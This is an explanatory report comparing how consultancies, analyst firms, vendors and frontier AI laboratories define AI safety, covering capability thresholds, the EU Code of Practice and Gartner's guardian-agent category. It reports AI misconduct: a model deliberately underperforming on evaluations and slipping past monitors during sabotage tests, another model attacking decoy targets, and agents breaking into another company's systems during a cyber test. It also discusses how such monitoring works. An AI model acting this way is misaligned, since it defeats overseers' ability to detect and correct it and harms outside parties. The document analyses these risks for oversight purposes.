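# How consultancy, analyst and vendor risk frameworks define AI safety for companies

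## Who tells companies what AI safety means

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, but people who use the phrase disagree about which harms it covers. Researchers at a US National Science Foundation workshop offered definitions ranging from a drone not hitting the ceiling to "avoiding catastrophic failures" (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025).

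Companies mostly encounter the term "AI safety" as customers. Most organisations buy AI rather than build it, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), an article by the British technology trade association techUK on the work of DSIT, the government's technology department. A buyer cannot easily examine a model that another firm trained, so it tends to rely on an enterprise framework, a published scheme that sets out which AI risks a company should manage and how. Most of the organisations that write these frameworks also sell advice, software, certificates or insurance. How they define safety affects what a buyer tests, what it pays for and what it leaves to others.

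### Three senses of "AI safety"

Product safety, the oldest sense of "safety" and the one engineers use, means preventing a product from injuring people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces its methods to the nuclear industry of the Cold War. The paper quotes the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Someone has to decide how much risk society will tolerate before engineers can gather evidence that a particular system, in a particular setting, stays below that limit. The limit is often a number. On one common scale, the Safety Integrity Levels, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed at the strictest level, and once in ten at the laxest.

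Enterprise safety means keeping a company's AI accurate, lawful, secure and fair. A typical example is the consulting firm Protiviti's *Guide to AI Governance*, written for executives and boards. Its list of ethical principles groups safety with privacy and security in one entry, which covers protecting personal data, deploying AI safely and securely, and obeying regulations. Companies are often worried about harm to themselves. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) reports that most companies seeking outside checks on their AI wanted to protect their reputation. Enterprise safety also includes protection against hacking, which some academics treat separately. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits AI safety to unintended harm and classes attacks under security.

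Frontier safety means preventing catastrophe from highly capable models, where catastrophe means mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of human control over AI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies that train the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier laboratories. They publish their own policies on these risks, called frontier safety frameworks. Many researchers use "AI safety" to mean only frontier safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) shows that this usage persists even among people who define the field more broadly. Wikipedia's entry, for instance, opens with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks.

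Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the narrow usage is a mistake. They want "AI safety" to cover every effort to reduce harm from AI, including bias and privacy violations, because a field's boundary affects who counts as an expert and which harms get money and attention. Khlaaf and Myers West object to the laboratories' usage because, they argue, nobody can assess a model's safety without considering what it is used for, just as no aviation authority certifies a generic vehicle for every purpose. They add that tests of a model's abilities do not reveal the hazards of a specific use. They seem right about those hazards. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen has that ability in every use, and a company that checks only its own use will probably never discover it.

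A hypothetical pharmacy chain shows how the senses of AI safety can differ. The chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about orders and medicines. The chatbot runs on a model rented from a frontier AI laboratory. Staff test it with 1,000 typical questions. It answers 990 correctly, reveals no customer's data, treats customers alike and complies with the law. The risk officer had set a target of 98% correct answers, so the chatbot counts as safe in the enterprise sense.

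Three of the ten wrong answers, though, recommend a dangerously high dose. Three failures in a thousand is thirty times what the strictest Safety Integrity Level allows, and an engineer would want to fix the product before anyone used it. Suppose the laboratory's model can also guide a skilled person through making a dangerous virus. The pharmacy's thousand questions don't test that ability, and correcting the doses would not remove it. The pharmacy chain could switch to a small, old model that knows little biology. That would end the worry about viruses, but the chatbot would fail on enterprise safety if the weaker model invented refund rules and showed one customer another's prescriptions.

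### Terms that the frameworks share

The same pharmacy can illustrate the vocabulary that auditors, lawyers and risk managers bring to AI.

| Term | Meaning | In the pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The organisation that develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others | The laboratory that trains the model |
| Deployer | The organisation that uses an AI system in its own work | The pharmacy chain |
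| Model-level risk | A risk that comes from what a model can do or tends to do, whoever uses it | The model can help someone make a virus |
| Deployment-level risk | A risk that comes from how one organisation uses a model | The chatbot has access to every customer's prescriptions |
| Control | A rule, process or technical measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a problem | A filter passes every question about doses to a human pharmacist |
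| Assurance | An independent professional's conclusion, based on evidence, about whether something meets stated criteria | An outside auditor tests the filter and reports whether it catches 99.9% of such questions |
| Scope | What an assessment or certificate covers, and so what it leaves out | The auditor's report covers the filter but not the laboratory's model |
| Externality | Harm that falls on people other than those who buy or sell the product | An outbreak kills people who never used the pharmacy |

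The British government uses "assurance" more loosely than auditors do, for any means of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. A developer that tests its own model is supplying assurance under this definition, though not under the auditors' one. DSIT counted 524 firms that supplied assurance in the UK in 2024, and the largest group was AI developers, with 225 firms.

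### Five kinds of author

Industry analysts, of which Gartner is the best known, sell research subscriptions. They name product categories, describe what products in each should do, and compare suppliers. Security chiefs and heads of IT read this research before shortlisting suppliers. The *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (2026), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly sorts AI governance vendors into categories.

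Consultancies and accounting firms sell advice, and accounting firms also sell audits. They write for boards and senior executives, so their frameworks mix safety with strategy and profit. Protiviti's list of the features of "effective AI governance" begins with allocating resources to projects with a good expected return. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) scores companies on five dimensions (strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and controls on AI agents) and places them on a four-level scale. The about 500 organisations it surveyed averaged 2.3.

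McKinsey also reports that companies spending $25 million or more on responsible AI had higher scores and were far more likely to see large financial gains from AI. McKinsey advises on such programmes, so it has an interest in that finding, and company size may explain part of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by a Stanford University institute, reports from the same data that 41% of companies with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more. Most companies with revenue under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million.

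Software vendors such as IBM and Microsoft publish lists of AI risks alongside the products they sell to manage those risks. The lists' readers are mainly the technical and security staff who will install the products.

Standards bodies write documents that other framework writers borrow from. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sells its standards, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes its framework for free. Risk and compliance officers use both, and purchasing departments can copy them into questionnaires and contracts. Stanford HAI reports that 36% of surveyed organisations named ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, as an influence on their responsible AI decisions, and 33% named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. More of them, 60%, named a law, the EU's data protection regulation.

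Certifiers and insurers make up the fifth group. A certifier sells an independent check against a standard, and an accreditation body checks the certifier. This group overlaps with others. Schellman's *The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026) describes the company as both a top-50 accounting firm and the first ISO 42001 certifier accredited by ANAB, an American accreditation body. Insurers sell cover against losses, and techUK reports that they have begun to consider a company's assurance practices when deciding what to cover. Certificates are mostly useful to purchasing departments, which want a quick way to compare suppliers, while insurers' terms are mostly useful to risk officers.

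### Who reads them

Companies usually give responsibility for AI to staff who already had another job. In the survey that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey, which left out China, 21% of organisations gave the main responsibility for AI governance to information security, 19% to risk and compliance, 17% to specialised AI governance roles and 6% to legal departments. Protiviti recommends dividing the work the way banks and other large firms divide risk management. Business managers are responsible for the systems they run, risk and compliance teams set policy and monitor it, and internal auditors check both and report to the board.

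The risks that these organisations considered relevant fit that division of labour. Inaccuracy came top at 74%, followed by cybersecurity at 72% and regulatory compliance at 63%, while national security drew 12% and physical safety 7%. The organisations were judging their own exposure, and a retailer has little reason to select "national security", so the low figures don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. They do suggest that most corporate readers take AI safety to mean enterprise safety. One newer option, "autonomous/unintended system actions", drew 44%. It may be the closest to the laboratories' worry about losing control of AI, but a company could equally take it to mean an AI agent refunding the wrong customer.

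### What British managers meant in 2024

The meaning of safety already varied by industry before most of the current frameworks existed. *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024), a study for the British government that is now useful mainly as history, draws on a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and 30 interviews with leaders who developed or deployed AI in finance, human resources, or connected and autonomous vehicles.

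The vehicle companies talked about physical safety and wanted methods that promote safety engineering. Those in finance and human resources talked about bias and fairness in consumer banking and hiring. In its own report on the research, published that November, DSIT quotes a vehicle developer who wondered what "safe" actually means and could find no term that covered all of it.

Managers did not agree on a name for the checking either. Houghton and King found that 30% preferred "AI governance", 20% "AI quality assurance" and 13% "AI risk management". Another 10% preferred the government's term, "AI assurance", which one banker called "too woolly". Nearly everyone knew of risk assessments (98%) and compliance audits (94%), but only 35% knew of red teaming, in which testers pose as malicious users. Red teaming is one of the main safety methods at frontier laboratories, which use it to look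 for dangerous behaviour.

The study's contrast between industries relies heavily on the interviews, which covered three sectors in one country. The survey asked about terms rather than definitions of safety, so the study does not show how common each meaning was.

The government's response has been slow. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) proposed a consortium to turn AI assurance into a profession. techUK reported the consortium's launch in June 2026, with a voluntary code of ethics and a list of required skills among its first tasks.

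### Four questions for every framework

Since the same word can cover such different things, it helps to put the same four questions to each framework.

1. *Whose harm counts?* It may be the buyer's, its customers' or everyone's. A company has a financial reason to prevent losses that it will have to pay for. It has much less reason to spend money on an externality.

2. *Which risks does the framework name?* Many frameworks contain a risk taxonomy, an organised list of risks sorted into categories. A buyer that works through such a list may never consider a risk that is missing from it, and a list made up only of deployment-level risks leaves the model itself to the provider.

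3. *What evidence does it require?* A supplier might fill in a questionnaire, show an auditor its written policies, or let an outsider attack the system. The words are a poor guide to which of these took place. The managers in Houghton and King's study tended to think of an audit as an external check on compliance with principles, and of testing as a check on how well the system performs, so a product could pass an audit without anyone having tested it. Nor is the evidence always good. DSIT cites a finding by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves lead to harm.

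4. *What happens if a supplier fails?* The supplier might lose a sale, a certificate or its insurance cover, or nothing at all. techUK reports that purchasing teams are beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. A buyer with such a clause can hold the supplier to it. One that has only the supplier's promise to follow a voluntary framework may have to choose between putting up with the failure and finding another supplier.

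## What frontier laboratories count as catastrophic risk

The leading laboratories' frontier safety frameworks set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. The laboratory that trained a model can find out whether it could help someone make a virus, which a pharmacy chain using the model in its chatbot cannot easily do. Twelve companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such a framework have since done so.

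Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI make the strongest public models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains its own rules, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company complies with Californian and European law.

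All of the laboratories' frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Each laboratory tests its new models for these abilities and adds safeguards if it finds them. The frameworks therefore deal with model-level risks. A chatbot that invents a refund rule or reveals a customer's prescriptions does not cross any threshold. Anthropic addresses harms outside its policy through its usage rules and other research.

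### How much harm is catastrophic

OpenAI uses two very different limits. Its Preparedness Framework reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure people in the thousands, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would exceed only the second limit. The lower figures follow California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently because it is also meant to advance the science of managing these risks.

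Anthropic gives no general figure for how much harm counts as catastrophic. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, gives "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples, and covers legal definitions in separate documents. For new biological and chemical weapons, it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19. Google DeepMind distinguishes "severe" harm from "significant" harm but doesn't quantify either, so an outsider could not tell which category a $5 billion cyberattack would fall into.

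### Five risks that recur

All three laboratories have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic has a lower threshold for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it. It crosses the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom Anthropic thinks there are perhaps hundreds.

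Laboratories also have to decide what to compare the model's help with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, with the best models of 2023. The choice matters because each new model might add only a little to what the previous one could do, so a laboratory that always compared its latest model with the previous one might never find a dangerous increase.

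OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for models that could greatly help cyberattackers or carry out cyberattacks themselves. Anthropic's policy has no entry for cyberattacks in its table of thresholds and does not specify what level of hacking ability would require stronger protection. Anthropic could still discuss cyberattacks in its regular risk reports, since the policy sets only a minimum list of topics.

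**Loss of control over a misaligned model.** A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's threshold applies to a system that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive assets, and that is skilled enough at deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this risk to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

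The other two laboratories treat loss of control more tentatively. Google DeepMind places it at a "tracked" level, a category it introduced in 2026 for significant but not severe harm. A model reaches that level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists related abilities, such as a model copying itself or deliberately underperforming in tests, as research areas. OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers for loss of control, but the company calls them exploratory except where they concern AI improving itself.

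**Automated AI research.** If AI can do the work of AI researchers, models may improve faster than anyone can test them, and the other dangers may arrive close together. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

Anthropic counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two normal years would. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient, which together have the effect of 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. Two such years have the effect of 9 × 9 = 81 times as much, so progress has doubled when a single year brings that 81-fold increase.

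**Theft of model weights.** Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards. The laboratories all treat theft as a route to the other harms rather than as a capability threshold, so they plan stronger security for more dangerous models. Google DeepMind, which uses a security scale from the research institute RAND, recommends a strengthened level 2, intended to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals, for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends level 4 for a model that can fully automate AI research. It considered higher security for cyber models but thought that defenders could adapt and that the extra security would hinder innovation too much.

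The table shows where each laboratory places the main abilities, including two that fewer of them cover.

| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | One critical and one tracked level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research area | Grouped with biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Two thresholds | One critical level |
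| Loss of control | One threshold | Research areas and exploratory tiers | Tracked level only |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two critical levels |
| Large-scale manipulation | No threshold | Named in the governance framework, without tiers | Exploratory critical level |

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. It now argues that monitoring a model after release is often a better defence against influence campaigns than testing it beforehand. It also says that nobody can fully study the risk from nuclear weapons without access to classified information.

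### What crossing a threshold triggers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High for abilities that increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical for abilities that create new routes. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and those at Critical also need them during development. Under the governance framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds what it considers acceptable.

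Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the model reaches the critical level, staff write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal body must accept the safety case before the model goes to outside users. In this decision, the company may consider whether a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections.

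The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, making its commitment less firm. It now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to meet the industry standard alone.

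Anthropic's own plans are still fairly specific. For models that could help with known weapons, it will keep filters on dangerous requests, restrict who can bypass them, pay outsiders to look for weaknesses and protect the model weights. Every three to six months it will publish a report on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. It also promises to delay development in certain circumstances, for example if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It may pause in other circumstances too, but has not promised to.

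The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the risk reports. If a report's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors would pose anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve it.

### From a test to a release: OpenAI's Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI was developing a model, Astra, that it thought might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

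In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Because of this possibility, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

OpenAI had also paused part of its training for two weeks, as it explained on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It did so partly because of Astra and partly because its agents had recently broken into another company's systems during a cyber test. Under the new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring added about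 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had been made public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did well again and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

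Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to deal with malicious users and the possibility that the model would attack something on its own. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. To test for unauthorised behaviour, OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and placed decoy targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI added filters and monitoring around the model and limited its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

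OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI had relied on monitoring as a second line of defence. Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol in other tests, which is somewhat reassuring, but those tests are less informative if a model can hide what it is doing.

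The safeguards affect ordinary businesses too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might misclassify legitimate work as misuse. If a company connects its own software to Astra, the monitor may stop a harmless task.

OpenAI set the threshold, chose the tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough. It said it would also test the model with government agencies and safety organisations, but its framework left the decision about safeguards to the company.

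A model can also cause harm before its release. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It held back its largest planned training run and restarted it on August 28 after adding new safety and security requirements.

The frameworks cover internal use before release unevenly. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has already analysed in public. Other checks apply only at release. For example, Google DeepMind requires its review of safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse only before external deployment, although it also reviews risky internal uses of models that might escape control or speed up AI research.

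### How the frameworks score against other industries

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, compared the twelve companies' frameworks with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups. The score for each criterion could range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored the companies first, and two others checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

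| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Anthropic scored highest and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best commitments already in the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median (last row of the table). Many of the low scores are therefore not due to impossible standards.

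The largest gaps are in numerical thresholds. Engineers of protective systems can state how often a system is allowed to fail, but Stelling and colleagues found no AI company that stated what probability of severe harm it would accept. They also found none that set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. OpenAI's announcement about Astra reports 91.5% refusals but likewise gives no figure that would have stopped the release.

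The companies also had almost no process for discovering kinds of risk that they had not already listed. Measures against loss of control were the weakest part of their plans for treating risk, with a median score of 6%. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, counts eight of the twelve companies as having conditions for halting development. But Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% for the clarity and firmness of such commitments.

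California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but a violation may be hard to prove if the company has made only a vague promise, such as to act "as appropriate."

These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careless company with a detailed document could score higher than a careful one with a short document. The ranking also depends on the criteria. Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind here, but two other public ratings put Google DeepMind ahead. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and the criteria come from earlier work by some of the same researchers.

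The scores are also partly out of date. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which still had the older commitment to pause and lacked the current risk reports. Google DeepMind has since added a section on governance, its weakest area. However, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the section thin and says the company still relies on its own judgment with little external accountability.

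### Why laboratories leave thresholds open

The laboratories' most common explanation is that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it was becoming harder to show that a model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but called this judgment more subjective than it would like. It also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by that model.

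Thresholds are also hard to define. Anthropic revised one of its thresholds in April and again in July 2026, partly because it was unclear whether the threshold would be met if AI made research much faster but something else kept progress steady. Anthropic decided it would not, since the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It has also stopped listing specific safeguards for future models because it found the lists too rigid, and instead sets out what a developer would have to argue and about which threats.

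This explanation is fairly convincing for tests. Astra's perfect score made ExploitBench useless for measuring anything stronger, so a framework that named it as the only test would have needed rewriting immediately. The explanation is less convincing for the amount of risk a company will accept, because a laboratory can change its tests every month and still state the probability of disaster it will tolerate.

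The other explanation is competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Google DeepMind says that some of its recommended security measures would do little for society unless the whole industry adopted them. Both companies may be right, but a company that measures its own risk against that of its competitors can lower its standards whenever they lower theirs. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry in this way.

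### Who has the duty under the EU Code

The EU AI Act makes providers of powerful general-purpose models responsible for the models' large-scale, or "systemic", risks. A provider can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that it complies. The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to identify and test for systemic risks, decide which are acceptable, reduce the rest and report serious incidents. It names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capability; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI uses the same four categories in its governance framework.

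A pharmacy chain that rents a model has none of these duties, unless it modifies the model so heavily that the law treats it as the provider of a new one. It does have a right to some information under Article 53 of the Act, which requires the provider to give companies that build the model into their own AI systems enough documentation to understand what it can and cannot do. The documentation includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements for connecting to it, and the type and origin of its training data.

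Signatories send their full frameworks, and their reports on the risks of each model, to the EU's AI Office. Customers can read only what the laboratory makes public, such as OpenAI's governance framework, which the company describes as a summary of the document it prepares under the Code. A company that buys a finished chatbot from a software vendor has even less information, because Article 53 gives it no right to the laboratory's documentation and it has to ask the vendor.

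## Gartner's category of AI trust, risk and security management

A company that cannot inspect an AI laboratory's model can still control how its own staff and software use it. The analyst firm Gartner uses the term "AI trust, risk and security management" (AI TRiSM) to describe the market for products that help companies do this. Gartner has changed which products it includes as companies have moved from training their own prediction models to renting chatbots and AI agents.

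### From four pillars to four layers

Gartner promoted AI TRiSM in October 2022 in *Gartner Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2023* (Groombridge, 2022), alongside superapps and the metaverse. In a longer ebook, *Top Strategic Technology Trends 2023*, the Gartner analyst David Groombridge gave the category four pillars:

- *Explainability and model monitoring*: finding out why a model gave an answer, and noticing when its answers get worse.
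- *Model operations*: managing models as they move from development into daily use.
- *AI application security*: resisting attacks that try to mislead a model.
- *Privacy*: protecting the data that models use.

One of his examples was the Danish Business Authority, which tests its models for fairness and uses 16 of them to monitor financial transactions worth billions of euros.

These pillars suit an organisation that builds its own models. A pharmacy chain that rents a model cannot inspect its inner workings to explain its answers, but it can monitor the model's inputs and outputs. Gartner's Market Guide of February 2025 therefore describes four layers of technology that a buyer can put around any AI system, and explainability is no longer a separate category. Monitaur's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)* explains that only the top two layers, AI governance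 and runtime inspection, are new to AI. The other two, information governance and infrastructure, apply older technology to AI.

### What happens to one request

Palo Alto Networks' *A Guide to AI TRiSM* follows a single request through the layers. An employee asks the company's AI assistant to summarise a confidential document about a merger.

1. *AI governance.* The company keeps a catalogue of its AI systems, with a risk score and approved uses for each. The software looks up the assistant and the model behind it, and checks for any restrictions on confidential deals.
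2. *Information governance.* The software checks whether the employee may read the document, and whether someone has left it in a folder where it doesn't belong. If there is a problem, the request stops and the model never receives the document.
3. *Runtime inspection and enforcement.* Several programs examine the request, the text that the model receives and the summary that it writes. One looks for leaked deal terms, another for invented facts and another for content that breaks company rules. Each gives a risk score, and the system combines the scores. It returns a low-risk summary to the employee, sends a medium-risk one to a human reviewer and blocks a high-risk one.
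4. *Infrastructure.* This layer works throughout. Gateways confirm who is making the request and route it through the checks, isolated environments protect the data, and logs record what happened.

How a company combines the scores can determine whether it blocks the summary. Suppose three programs score the summary 5, 5 and 95 out of 100. The average is 35, which might count as low or medium risk, but a company that used the highest score would block the summary. Palo Alto Networks sells products for this work, so its example naturally shows the system catching what it should.

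The pharmacy's filter, which passes questions about doses to a human pharmacist, would belong to the runtime layer. It could stop the chatbot from recommending a dangerous dose. It might also stop the chatbot from telling customers how to make a virus, but the model would still have that ability wherever else people used it.

### Two primary risks and an undefined goal

Gartner's *Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models* lists two primary risks of using AI, the exposure of sensitive data and "inaccurate, illegal, hallucinatory or other unwanted results". Gartner's *AI Governance Requires More Than Policies* divides the risks in nearly the same way, into data risk and output risk.

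These two risks cover most of what can go wrong with an office assistant that reads files and writes text. "Unwanted" is broad enough that it would surely include instructions for making a weapon. But Gartner is concerned with "bad outcomes for enterprise users", so an output that harms only outsiders is at the edge of the definition. The division also fits agents less well, because an agent that deletes a database has neither exposed data nor produced a result for someone to read.

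Gartner's analysts do sometimes consider wider risks. Mindgard's *Gartner AI TRiSM Market Guide* (2025), a vendor's summary of Gartner's guide, lists third-party risks among companies' main concerns, which gives a buyer some reason to consider the model's supplier. Avivah Litan, an analyst who helped write Gartner's guide, mentions social harm in *4 reasons organizations should incorporate AI TRiSM into their AI models*.

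Only some of Gartner's lists of goals include safety. Groombridge's list contained governance, trustworthiness, fairness, reliability, robustness, efficacy and privacy, but not safety. The definition in the 2025 Guide, which Lasso Security (2025) quotes in full, added safety and dropped robustness and efficacy. Gartner's page on the two primary risks describes much the same products as the Guide, but its list of goals omits safety. Since the products are much the same whether or not safety is listed, the word probably has little influence on what they do.

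The 2025 definition ties safety to company policy without explaining what safety is. In it, the four layers "support enterprise policies", and those policies help to assure safety. So the buyer decides what is safe enough, and the software enforces that decision. The pharmacy's risk officer, who accepted 98% correct answers, could buy all four layers and enforce that target perfectly. The company makes this decision even though its customers bear much of the harm, whereas product safety depends on what society will accept.

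### Agents that supervise agents

AI agents can send emails, change files and spend money, so a company may want to stop a bad action before it happens. In February 2026 Gartner published its first Market Guide for guardian agents, which it defines as agents that supervise other AI agents. Gartner writes that most guardian agents are still prototypes or pilots, as quoted in an article that Orchid Security, a vendor in this market, contributed to The Hacker News (2026).

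Gartner has fairly strict requirements for calling a product a guardian agent. According to *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, a practitioner's notes on the Guide, the product must keep a catalogue of agents and their owners, continually check the agents' security and compliance, and inspect their actions as they happen. A product that can monitor agents but not intervene does not qualify.

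Gartner recommends that the guardian run simple checks before those that need more computing. Suppose an agent is about to pay a supplier $9,000. A fixed rule confirms that the payment is below the agent's $10,000 limit. A statistical check then compares it with earlier payments to that supplier. If it looks unusual, a language model assesses whether it makes sense given the agent's instructions. When the stakes are high or the context is unclear, the guardian can go directly to the language model.

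A guardian can itself malfunction or fall under an attacker's control. Gartner therefore recommends giving it as few permissions as possible, filtering what it reads and writes, and limiting it to approved actions that staff can reverse. Gartner also advises companies to keep permanent logs and watch for changes in how often the guardian intervenes.

The category covers misbehaving agents. DTEX's *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026) quotes Gartner's warning that agents "can't be trusted to follow instructions as intended", and the required features include evaluating an agent's alignment. But "alignment" here means agreement with the buyer's goals and rules. In Bigeye's *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026), guardians keep agents within "enterprise goals, policies, and risk boundaries". The 2025 Guide classed "misguided AI behavior" as an internal violation of company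 policy. Gartner (2025) named reputational damage and disruption to operations as the consequences of agents deviating from their intended behaviour.

Whether an agent's behaviour is labelled a policy breach or misalignment often makes little practical difference at the time. If an agent tries to delete a customer database, the guardian should stop it, whether the cause is a vague instruction, a software bug or a goal the model acquired in training. The label matters more afterwards. A company that records a policy breach will probably tighten the agent's permissions and carry on. A laboratory that suspected misalignment would want to know whether the same model was misbehaving for other customers, but a company that has logged only policy breaches has no particular reason to tell the laboratory about them.

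An agent that hides what it is doing is harder to oversee. OpenAI's monitors sometimes missed sabotage by Astra in tests, and a corporate guardian would usually have less information about a model than its developer does. Enforcing a company's goals also does not protect outsiders from an agent that harms them in pursuit of those goals.

### A national shutdown by 2028

Gartner (2026) predicted in February that a misconfigured AI system will shut down essential national services in a G20 country by 2028. Its example is a power network that uses AI to balance supply and demand, where a misconfigured model could mistake ordinary demand for instability and cut off electricity to whole regions or even countries.

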